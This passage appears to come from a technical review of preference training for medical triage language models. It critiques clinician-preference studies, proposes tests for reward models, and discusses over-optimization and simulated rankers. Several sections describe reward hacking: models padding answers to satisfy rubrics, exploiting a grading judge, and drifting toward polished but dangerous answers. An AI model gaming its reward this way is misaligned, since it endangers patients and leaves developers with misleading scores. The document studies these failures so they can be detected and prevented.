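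Choosing the most preferred model would have been a poor way to find the safest one. But these figures don't show that clinicians preferred dangerous answers, because the models answered different questions. Clinicians in each specialty chose models that suited their work, and models that can read images received more of the difficult image cases.

Suppose one model answers only hard questions and gives a dangerous answer 18 percent of the time, while its competitors do so 30 percent of the time. Another model answers only easy questions and does so 5 percent of the time, while its competitors do so 3 percent of the time. If clinicians choose the safer answer whenever there is one and choose at random otherwise, the first model will win more than half of its comparisons and the second will win fewer than half. The first model then ranks higher despite giving dangerous answers more often,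 although no clinician preferred a dangerous answer to a safe one. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models faced different tasks, but they still use the ranking as central evidence for a gap between preference and safety.

Several of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile:

- The text mentions negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy among some of the most preferred models. In the main table, no model has a negative average for harmlessness. The only negative average for accuracy, −0.09, belongs to QwenVl Max, which ranks ninth.
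- The paper describes 13 models, but the table has 12.
- In an analysis by length, harmlessness failures range from 22.0 percent for short prompts to 49.7 percent for long answers. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the 18.0 percent of the worst model in the main table, so the two analyses must use different data or definitions.
- A chart gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The main table's figures give about −0.06.

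The last discrepancy affects the paper's main claim. If −0.61 is the correlation between failure rate and strength of preference, the more popular models failed less often, which is the opposite of what the title suggests. If it is the correlation with rank, where 1 is the best, they failed more often. A correlation of −0.06 suggests no relationship, but with only 12 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

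Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, using 18,685 comparisons from the same platform. They used the same number of clinicians and models, so their paper is an earlier analysis rather than an independent replication.

These objections leave a finding that is narrower than the paper's title but still important for a safety case. Clinicians do prefer some answers that would fail a safety check, and their preference alone doesn't reveal the failure. In roughly two of every five audited comparisons, their choice also carried no information about harmlessness. But the data don't show that clinicians often put style ahead of dangers they had noticed.

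Training on such preferences may even improve safety on average. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to tune a 70-billion-parameter model. The hospital says the model improved on 11 dimensions, including safety, but its announcement gives no figures for the improvement. Carra (2026), in *Keeping humans in the loop*, lists the study as still under review. The average rating could also improve without any change in the rate of rare, severe failures.

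### Failures by specialty and length

Failure rates in the MOOVE data vary greatly between specialties. In the table, "dangerous" means an answer failed on accuracy, harmlessness or both.

| Specialty | Answers | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, reading ECGs | 1,226 | 24.4% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 25.0% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
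| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results support the earlier advice to report each specialty separately and exclude those without enough evidence. An overall win rate would hide the ECG failures almost completely. But the paper's description of general surgery as a "safe haven" is too strong. With no failures in 41 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 7 percent, even if the answers are independent.

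The questions also differed in difficulty. Interpreting an ECG image is a different task from drafting a reply to a written message. The endocrinology prompts had a median length of 15 words and none exceeded 57, while every intensive care prompt was longer than 57 words.

Differences within a specialty can be just as large. In infectious diseases, the average harmlessness score was 1.58 for answers to prompts of up to 57 words, 0.22 for prompts of 58 to 114 words and −0.19 for longer prompts. These averages are uncertain because only about eight of the 44 prompts in that specialty had more than 57 words. Still, a triage developer should report results by message length as well as by specialty, because longer messages can matter more. For example, the man's message about his fall, his head and his knee is longer and more important than a question about a sore knee.

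Elhassan and colleagues repeated their analysis of safety and surface features within specialties. The safety share was 33.6 percent in urology, 42.2 percent in surgery, 45.2 percent in pediatrics and 45.9 percent in internal medicine. They take this to confirm that expertise doesn't stop fluent writing from swaying clinicians. The analysis can't show that, since it doesn't compare experts with non-experts and still counts completeness as a surface feature. All six groups in the published table, including one labeled "All Practices", fall below the overall safety share of 48.3 percent. Together they account for only 40 percent of the comparisons, so safety ratings probably predicted preference better in the rest.

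### Correcting preferences with safety ratings

As a remedy, the team proposes a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician preferred answer A but rated answer B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the team counts the comparison as a win for B. When they refit the Bradley-Terry model this way, several of the ranked models changed places.

This rule would reverse at most about 6 percent of the audited choices at the published contradiction rates. Such a small correction can change the models' ranking because some were nearly tied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma, for example, had preference scores of 0.02 and 0.01, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

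The rule also ignores how serious the difference is. It reverses a choice when the preferred answer scores +1 and the other +2, although both may be safe enough to send. If both answers score −2, it leaves the choice alone, and one dangerous answer still earns a win. It also can't correct for a danger that the clinician missed. A developer would do better to leave the preferences as they are and report next to them how many of each model's answers scored −1 or lower. (Using safety ratings during training is a separate matter, which depends on how the reward model handles them.)

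### MedArena's evidence on style

The MedArena data partly contradict the idea that style drives preference. Wu and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the chance of winning depends on five style features (length, headers, lists, bold text and citations) as well as model quality. The ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96. Controlling for style should have reordered the models if style explained most of the preferences.

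The top of the ranking did change slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell by 46 points, from 1139 to 1093, and GPT-4o overtook it. The largest change was a rise of 50 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still came second to last. (The text also ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is missing from the tables of overall ratings.)

Two features were statistically significant. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.631, so having one standard deviation more of it than the competing answer would raise an otherwise even chance of winning to about 65 percent. Lists lowered the chance of winning, with a coefficient of −0.399. Answers with a lot of bold text often contain lists too, and an answer with one standard deviation more of both would have only a 56 percent chance of winning. Length, headers and citations had no significant effect in this model.

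Style can therefore affect individual choices without changing the ranking of models much. In training, developers usually compare several answers from the same model, which may differ mainly in formatting, so a stable ranking of different models doesn't show what the tuned model would learn from pairs of its own answers.

MedArena also can't show that the remaining preference reflects safety, because it collected no safety ratings. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their 1,571 choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. Some of the detail was clinically relevant. One clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis. Another liked an answer's formatting, and the recorded choice alone would not distinguish between these reasons.

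### How a rare danger is outvoted

An invented example shows how preference training could favor a dangerous answer even if physicians usually reject the danger. Suppose that when two answers are equally safe, physicians choose the more polished one 65 percent of the time. When two answers are equally polished and one leaves out something urgent, they reject the dangerous one 60 percent of the time. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model adds up advantages, polish is worth

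log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

and the dangerous omission costs

log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

Suppose a polished answer with the omission competes against a plain, safe one. If the two effects are additive, the polished answer has a net advantage of 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21, which corresponds to a 55 percent chance of winning. The dangerous answer is therefore favored even though each preference is reasonable on its own.

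Training can greatly amplify this narrow majority. Under the formula that RLHF and DPO share, tuning multiplies the odds of the polished but dangerous answer by exp(0.21/β), or about 8.5 when β is 0.1. If the SFT model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal tuned model would give the dangerous one 89 percent of the time.

The result doesn't depend on the assumption that the effects are additive, which is questionable because a physician who notices a serious danger will probably reject the answer however well it reads. Suppose instead that physicians who notice the omission always choose the safe answer, and those who miss it choose at random between equally polished answers. A rejection rate of 60 percent then means that only 20 percent notice the omission. When the answer with the omission is polished and the safe one is plain, the other 80 percent choose the polished answer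 65 percent of the time. The polished answer therefore wins 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 percent of the comparisons, which is still a majority.

In this version, the safe answer wins if more than 23 percent of physicians notice the omission. More than that will notice many errors. In Biro's simulation, physicians edited more than half of the erroneous drafts. The example therefore describes a subtle danger, such as a blow to the head that a patient mentions in passing, rather than a typical error.

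Rarity makes the problem worse because the reward model has few examples from which to learn how bad the omission is. If 5,000 pairs differ in polish, the 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of polish runs from about 0.56 to 0.68. If only 100 pairs contain the omission, the interval for its penalty runs from about 0.01 to 0.81, so the model might learn to avoid the omission or learn almost nothing about it. Collecting thousands of ordinary pairs would measure the advantage of polish more precisely but would not help with the omission.

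### Counting the pairs that matter

For a safety claim, the most useful comparisons are those in which exactly one answer is dangerous. The overall contradiction rate mixes these with comparisons where a physician preferred a +1 to a +2. A better audit sorts every pair by whether each answer fails, using ratings from a second physician who doesn't know which answer the first one chose. These invented results are for 1,000 pairs:

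| | Chosen answer acceptable | Chosen answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer acceptable | 840 | 10 |
| Rejected answer fails | 90 | 60 |

In 100 of the 1,000 pairs, one answer was dangerous and the other was acceptable. The physicians chose the dangerous answer in 10 of those 100 pairs, an error rate of 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 18 percent. Dividing the 10 errors by all 1,000 pairs gives 1 percent, which understates the error rate because the other 900 pairs did not offer that choice.

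Seventy of the chosen answers fail, and 60 of these come from pairs in which both answers were dangerous. The physicians could not have prevented those 60 through better judgment, because they had no safe answer to choose. The "both unsafe" option for rankers would keep such pairs out of training.

Ordinary messages contain few red flags and would produce few pairs in which exactly one answer is dangerous. To get enough of these pairs, the developers will have to select messages with red flags or plant errors in safe answers. They will also have to report the results for these pairs separately from those for ordinary messages.

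## Testing the reward model and its safety constraints

Good preference pairs help only if training on them produces the right preferences. In RLHF, the reward model represents those preferences, so developers can test it before it influences any answers. They have it score two answers to the same prompt, one of which physicians judged safer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the safer answer scores higher, and its margin on a pair is the difference between the two scores.

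### Holding out whole cases

Developers should test the reward model on prompts that were not in its training data. If they split the ranking A, B, C, D into six pairs, hold out one at random for testing and train on the other five, the training pairs will already imply the result of the test pair half the time. They should therefore keep all answers to a prompt in the same set, along with reworded versions of the prompt and other messages from the same patient.

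Lyu and colleagues saw the effect of memorization in a pilot study for ClinAlign. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a small language model on 3,000 HealthBench questions, with answers written to meet the grading criteria. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 percent, but its score on 2,000 held-out questions showed no lasting improvement.

Average accuracy on held-out cases can also mislead. The ProMedical test set contains 5,505 comparisons from 795 cases, and only 230 of the comparisons concern safety. Geng and colleagues used it to test several models as judges, including their own reward model. In the table, proficiency means clinical accuracy and completeness, and guessing would score 50 percent.

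| Judge | Accuracy on proficiency pairs | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 77.4% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model | 79.4% | 60.4% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B, a medical one | 77.2% | 53.0% |

PairRM is right on 79.3 percent of all comparisons but does little better than guessing on the safety pairs, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well a model handles safety. The ProMedical model does much better on these pairs, but it still gets 29 of the 230 wrong, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on them runs from about 82 to 91 percent. Results by specialty would be far less certain. Emergency medicine, for example, has only about 17 test cases (2.1 percent of the total), and ophthalmology has about 10 (1.2 percent).

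Accuracy should also be broken down by the severity of the error, since confusing two doses of a vitamin is less serious than confusing two doses of insulin. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that 86 physicians reviewed, sorts errors in medical reasoning into 14 types and grades their severity by fixed rules. The triage developers could grade the errors in their hazard log the same way.

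### Pairs that differ in one detail

Developers can use matched pairs of answers, which differ in only one detail, to test whether a reward model detects danger. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge medical answers about images, draws each pair at random from several models' outputs. If a judge model picks the safer answer in such a pair, it may have detected the danger or merely preferred the longer text.

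| What differs | First answer | Second answer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Paracetamol, at most 4 g a day | The same text with 8 g | First scores clearly higher |
| Red flag | Tells the man on warfarin to get his head injury assessed today | The same reply with an equally long sentence about resting the knee instead | First scores clearly higher |
| Length | A safe reply | The same advice in twice as many words | Nearly equal scores |
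| Format | A safe reply in plain paragraphs | The same words with headings and bold text | Nearly equal scores |
| Danger against polish | A plain reply with the urgent advice | A longer, formatted reply without it | First scores clearly higher |

Allergies need a slightly different test because the dangerous detail is in the patient's message. For a patient with mild pneumonia, amoxicillin is usually a better choice than doxycycline, but a penicillin allergy reverses that. The developers score an answer recommending each drug, with and without the allergy in the message. The reward model must score the amoxicillin answer higher without the allergy and the doxycycline answer higher with it. Comparing only the amoxicillin answer's scores across the two messages would not test this, because the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts.

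*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found that standard metrics mislead on paired tests like these. The study tested 15 language models on matched clinical texts, one correct and one with an error. A model that flags every text as wrong finds all the errors and has an F1-score of 0.67, although it can't tell the two texts apart. It scores zero if it earns credit only when it both flags the wrong text and passes the correct one. The models often found the relevant evidence but misjudged it. The experiments covered only errors that replace a correct detail with a wrong one, so a triage developer would have to write their own pairs to test for missing warnings.

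A reward model gets full credit for a pair even if it scores the safe answer only 0.01 higher, so the developers should also report its margins. If the margin on the red-flag pairs is small, differences in length and formatting can easily outweigh it, and the model then fails the test in the last row of the table.

### The same tests after DPO

To run these tests after DPO, the developers calculate the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), for both answers in a pair and compare the results. They feed the prompt and each answer to the tuned model (π) and the SFT model (π₀), and add up the log-probabilities each model assigns to the answer's tokens. This requires access to both models' probabilities.

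Unlike a reward model's test, this test can count a pair as correct when the tuned model is still much more likely to give the dangerous answer. Suppose the SFT model was 50 times as likely to give a dangerous answer as a safe one, and DPO reduced that to 20 times. With β at 0.1, the safe answer's implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × log(50/20), or about 0.09, so the pair counts as correct. The developers should therefore report the answers' probabilities as well as their implicit rewards, and have physicians grade answers that the tuned model writes.

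Experiments outside medicine support this caution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relationship with how often GPT-4 preferred a DPO model's summaries, and the training loss predicted this no better. A regression also showed that answer length alone explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models, which is a reason to run the length test on the small models common in medical projects.

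### How over-optimization happens

A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, so it scores some kinds of answer too high. Suppose it has learned that physicians like replies that mention several possible causes. At first, training on its scores makes the triage drafts more thorough. But the reward model gives its highest scores to replies with even more causes, so the reward keeps rising as the drafts get worse, until they list a dozen causes and bury the urgent one. By then the drafts look unlike anything the physicians ranked, and the reward model's scores for them are largely unreliable.

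Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in general-purpose models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. For the optimization, they used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

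They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's answers and shows how far it has moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each setup, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, the score falls to 0.75, although the chosen answer's proxy score is higher than at d = 2.

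Two more results from Gao and colleagues matter for small medical projects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were barely better than chance, though newer models may need fewer. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, meant to limit over-optimization, had only the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from it. They warn that the second result may depend on their settings.

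More data delays the decline, but with rapidly diminishing returns. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40 percent. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels, which is encouraging given how often physicians disagree.

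The theory also implies that K should be no larger than about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p reflects how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt. With 5,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.5 if all of them are relevant and 3.9 if only one in 100 is. The theory is highly simplified, but if it holds even roughly, training that stops at the best point for ordinary messages has already gone too far for rare emergencies.

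### Evidence from medical training

The medical evidence comes mostly from models trained on written criteria, which a judge model checks one by one, rather than on physicians' rankings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions improved until about step 240, when its score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2 percent. Its score then fell to an average of 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every step so that the list keeps changing during training.

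*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a much larger loss in clinical consultation. Training raised the coverage score by five points, but the appropriateness score, based on criteria held out from training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. The result was the same at both model sizes and in every repetition. Two language models then compared pairs of answers without seeing any criteria. One chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other chose it in nearly all. These judges weren't physicians, but their choices make it unlikely that the drop was only an artifact of the held-out criteria.

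Padding is one likely cause. If each criterion earns either a point or nothing, a longer answer can cover more criteria and loses nothing for errors. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), models trained with this scoring earned higher rewards during training than a model that lost points for incorrect content (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75), but they did worse on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). The model trained with deductions also wrote the shortest answers.

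### A stopping rule based on harm

Reward keeps rising after the quality of answers has begun to fall, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. They should save the model at regular intervals and have each saved version answer the same set of red-flag cases, none of which appeared in training. Physicians who don't know which version wrote each answer then mark the severe failures.

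Suppose the SFT model has 20 severe failures in 300 cases. The first saved version corrects nine of them and introduces three new ones, leaving 14. The second corrects ten and introduces nine, leaving 19. The developers should go back to the first version, even though the second has the higher reward. They also need to look at the new failures individually, because a total of 19 makes it look as if little has changed since SFT.

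Grading each version of the model takes 25 hours at five minutes a case, so the developers can't check every training step. They should run several checks early in training. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, many DPO runs performed best after a quarter of the data, so a single check after a full pass would have missed the peak.

Counts this small are uncertain, and even the drop from 20 to 14 could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Choosing the best of several versions also makes its result look better than it is. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on new cases, with the sample sizes the safety claim requires. If two versions are hard to tell apart, the earlier one is better because it has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

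### A safety score that overrides preference

Developers can also change what they reward. ProMedical, which Geng and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, scores safety separately from other qualities. Its reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a criterion, and scores the answer on that criterion alone. The criteria cover proficiency, bonus features such as empathy, and safety violations. Of two answers, the one with fewer violations wins. Proficiency decides only if they tie on violations, and bonus features only if they tie on both.

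For reinforcement learning, a formula combines the three into one number:

reward = (P + αE, limited to between 0 and 1 + m) − λV

P runs from 0 to 1, E and V are counts, α sets the value of a bonus, and m leaves room for bonuses above a perfect P. The penalty λ has to be at least 1 + m, so that one violation cancels everything an answer can earn. (It should really be larger than 1 + m. If the two are equal, a brilliant answer with one violation ties with a safe answer that has no value at all.)

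This is a better design than a single preference score, but the veto has gaps. V counts violations without weighing their severity, so an answer with one fatal error ranks above an answer with two minor ones. The veto also stops working when every answer is unsafe. ProMedical trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes eight answers to a prompt and learns from how each compares with the group's average. If all eight contain one violation, the penalty lowers every score and the average equally, and training favors the most polished dangerous answer. Developers can avoid this by skipping such groups or adding a safe answer written by a physician.

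The third gap is that the ProMedical reward model misses 13.2 percent of violations. Suppose 10 percent of the SFT model's answers are dangerous, so that about 1.3 percent of all its answers are both dangerous and undetected, and suppose these score 0.2 higher than the safe ones because they read better. With ProMedical's KL penalty of 0.04, the ideal tuned model would multiply their odds relative to safe answers by exp(0.2/0.04), or about 148, and give such an answer roughly two-thirds of the time. Real training stops well short of that ideal but moves in the same direction. The developers should therefore measure detection again on the tuned model's own answers, because tuning favors dangerous answers that the veto misses.

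It is hard to tell from the paper how much the veto helped. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary penalty, the safety score fell from 90.3 to 82.7 percent, and they report that the language model wrote very long answers to offset the penalty. But in the main table, 90.3 is the proficiency score, and the 88.5 listed beside it as overall accuracy matches a safety score. If the safety and overall accuracy columns were swapped, the veto raised the safety score by only about 1.5 points.

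The headline result has a similar problem. The abstract says that training an 8-billion-parameter model with the ProMedical reward model improved its accuracy by 22.3 percent and its safety by 21.7 percent. These figures are almost identical to the differences between the reward model and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model in a table that compares how well they judge answers. The table for the tuned model also repeats three of the reward model's scores to the second decimal. ProMedical therefore provides fairly good evidence that a specialized reward model recognizes unsafe answers better than general models do, but weak evidence that the tuned model gives safer answers.

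### Who writes the criteria

A safety veto can only block answers that violate its criteria. Geng and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about endurance sports and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after a heart procedure. The safety criterion they show for it covers discriminatory language against athletes and the disclosure of private patient data. An answer that told the patient to ignore fainting during exercise would pass this criterion. This is one example from a large dataset, but it shows that a criterion labeled "safety" can miss a clinical danger.

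ClinAlign gave physicians a larger role. For each of its 7,034 answer pairs, GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the physicians' preference. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the corrections. This took one round for 75.3 percent of the sets and two or three for the rest. Lyu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge its answers against the criteria. They also condensed the criteria into 119 general principles, such as giving ordered next steps when an emergency is possible, and used these to generate criteria for 16,872 more questions.

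The table gives scores in percent. LLMEval-Med is a separate benchmark based on health records and scenarios written by experts.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
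| From the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| From the principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The unedited drafts account for 16.0 points of the 17.7-point rise from 5.2 to 22.9 percent. On safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts scored higher than the one trained on the physicians' versions. Perhaps GPT-5.1 could already produce most of what the physicians would have asked for, or perhaps the physicians added things that these benchmarks, which language models grade, don't measure well. The physicians' edits helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on reasoning.

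These results therefore don't show whether drafted criteria share the drafting model's blind spots. Editing is a weak safeguard against such blind spots because omissions are hard to notice in a plausible list. A direct test would be to have physicians write criteria for a few hundred red-flag cases before they see any draft, and then count the dangers that appear only in their lists. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes automatic repair before training. This can remove defects that a model could exploit, but it probably can't add a criterion for a danger that none of the models involved has recognized.

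The judge is a separate source of error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this error by having three stronger models grade the same answers against the same criteria and accepting only their unanimous verdicts. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the panel's, the model has learned to exploit the judge. This comparison can't reveal gaps in the criteria, because they affect both scores equally.

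ClinAlign's benchmark results also can't show that patients would come to less harm. HealthBench adds up points, so an answer can miss an emergency and still earn most of the remaining points for clear and complete advice. The training also resembled the test, since Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as the judge partly because it agreed with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, on 87.6 percent of 11,446 judgments about HealthBench answers. After training on the physicians' criteria, the small model beat GPT-4.1 on HealthBench Hard by 22.9 to 16.0 percent, but trailed it on medical reasoning by 46.1 to 60.4. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly improves the quality of responses rather than the underlying reasoning, and they report no patient outcomes. To support a safety claim, they would need physicians who had never seen the criteria to count severe failures in new cases.

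## What simulated rankings can and cannot validate

Nearly every check described so far needs physicians' time, which is expensive and slow to arrange, so developers run part of the work with simulated rankers. These are programs or language models that produce rankings in place of a physician. A simulated ranker can label thousands of pairs overnight for a few dollars. The results of training on those labels are good evidence that the training code works, but very weak evidence that the tuned model's advice is safe.

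### Four ways to simulate a ranking

The simplest simulated ranker is a short program whose preferences the developers choose. For the man on warfarin, they might give an answer two points for recommending paracetamol, one for mentioning the warfarin clinic and minus five for recommending ibuprofen. The program looks for these features in each answer, adds up the points and picks the higher total, either always or with the Bradley-Terry probability. The developers wrote the rule, so they know the correct order of every pair. But the program can judge only features that code can detect, and the method assumes that physicians weigh answers by something like a points system. (The gold reward model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues was a more elaborate ranker of this kind.)

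A developer can also ask a language model to judge as a physician would. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, used language models in this role to prepare training data for medical reasoning. For each question, their model writes five chains of reasoning. A judge model scores each chain from 0 to 5 for coverage and for factual accuracy, and from 0 to 1 for redundancy. The method converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 and combines them as

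coverage × accuracy × (1 − redundancy)

The method then drops the lowest-scoring chain and ranks the other four for training. Multiplying the scores is sensible because good coverage can't fully make up for poor accuracy. If the conversion simply divides by five, a chain with 5 for coverage, 2 for accuracy and 0.1 for redundancy scores 0.36, while a chain with 4, 4 and 0.1 scores 0.58. But the method depends on the judge noticing what a careful physician would notice. If the judge misses the factual error in the first chain and gives it 5 for accuracy, that chain scores 0.90 and ranks first.

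Rules based on physicians' flowcharts bring in more medical knowledge. In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended their earlier work with six such rules. They prepared 4,000 entries, each containing a conversation history, the doctor's real reply, an alternative written by ChatGPT, and three rounds of conversation that might follow each reply. These later rounds let the annotating model judge a question partly by what it leads to. They argue that general goals such as fluency and safety are too simple to capture how doctors adapt to a patient's condition, and they found flowcharts particularly effective for this.

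Flowchart rules work only if the chart covers the patient's problem. If the branch for knee pain contains no question about other medicines, the rules will favor a reply without one. In a second version of the method, language-model agents write a dialogue flow for each patient. This covers more conditions with less work from experts, but it makes the rankings depend on the language model's medical knowledge again.

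The fourth method needs no judge, because it labels answers by who wrote them. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, used it to train a medical chatbot with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training record can influence the model. The preferred answer in each pair is a physician's real reply from a collection of online consultations. The rejected answer comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model playing a non-expert, with instructions to be brief and general and to avoid a detailed list of possible diagnoses. Filters remove machine answers that are shorter than ten words, repetitive or refusals. This produces roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs without any physician ranking anything. (The paper's pseudocode describes a different method, in which a language model scores several candidate answers and picks the best and worst.)

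This labeling treats the physician's reply as always better, even if it was hurried or missed something. It also makes the rejected answers bad in one particular way, because the machine is instructed to be vague. A reward model can therefore separate the pairs by scoring specific answers above general ones. Bhujel intends the reward model to prefer expert answers to "generic or hedged alternatives". But an answer that is confident, specific and wrong, classed as false confidence in the triage model's hazard log, resembles the preferred ones.

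One of the filters may make this worse. It discards every pair of answers with a similarity score above 0.90, because near-duplicates teach the reward model little about quality in general. Two answers that differ only in whether the daily limit for paracetamol is 4 g or 8 g would probably exceed that score, so the filter would remove the kind of pair that best teaches a reward model to recognize a dangerous detail.

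The results illustrate how hard it is to judge such a model without clinicians. A jury of three language models gave the final chatbot 3.1 for safety, compared with 2.57 for the version before preference training. Automated rules found harmful advice in 2 of 500 answers from the final chatbot and 1 of 500 from the earlier version. Across all four privacy settings, they found 10 harmful answers in 2,000 after preference training and 5 in 2,000 before. These counts are too small to show that the chatbot became more dangerous, but they don't support the jury's rating of it as safer. Bhujel says the rule-based checks are no substitute for evaluation by clinicians.

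### AlpacaFarm and the choice of training method

The best-known test of simulated rankings did not involve medicine. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions about training methods using simulated preferences as they would using human ones. The goal was to choose a method in simulation, then retrain the model on human preferences before anyone used it.

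AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers who had passed a 25-question test chose the better answer in each pair. The simulated version used 13 annotators built on OpenAI models, five on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on the older Davinci003. The annotators also differed in their prompts and examples, with one told to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones.

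The team then flipped 25 percent of the simulated training labels at random, to imitate people who don't always choose consistently. Flipping a quarter of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses, so the team had to pay for only half the labels. Labeling 1,000 pairs this way cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

Without the flips, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another crowdworker. The simulated annotators also shared people's preference for longer answers, choosing them in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 62 percent for people.

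The main test compared the trained models' performance in the two settings. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against Davinci003, first when simulated annotators both labeled the training data and judged the comparisons, then when people did both. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answers alone.

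| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results. That figure includes models the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and the base LLaMA, which were easy to place near the top or bottom. Without them, the correlation is 0.94. This lower figure is based on the six remaining models in the table that have both results, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the two SFT models.

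Six models in random order would match this well less than 1 percent of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But two of the six involve no preference training. The other four are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. For a small medical project, the most important gap is that the team never tested DPO with human preferences.

The order of the methods transferred from simulated to human preferences better than their settings did. PPO worked best with a penalty strength of 0.002 on simulated preferences and 0.02 on human ones. The trained models transferred even less well. When people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated preferences, it won 43 percent of comparisons, slightly less than the 44 percent for the SFT model it started from.

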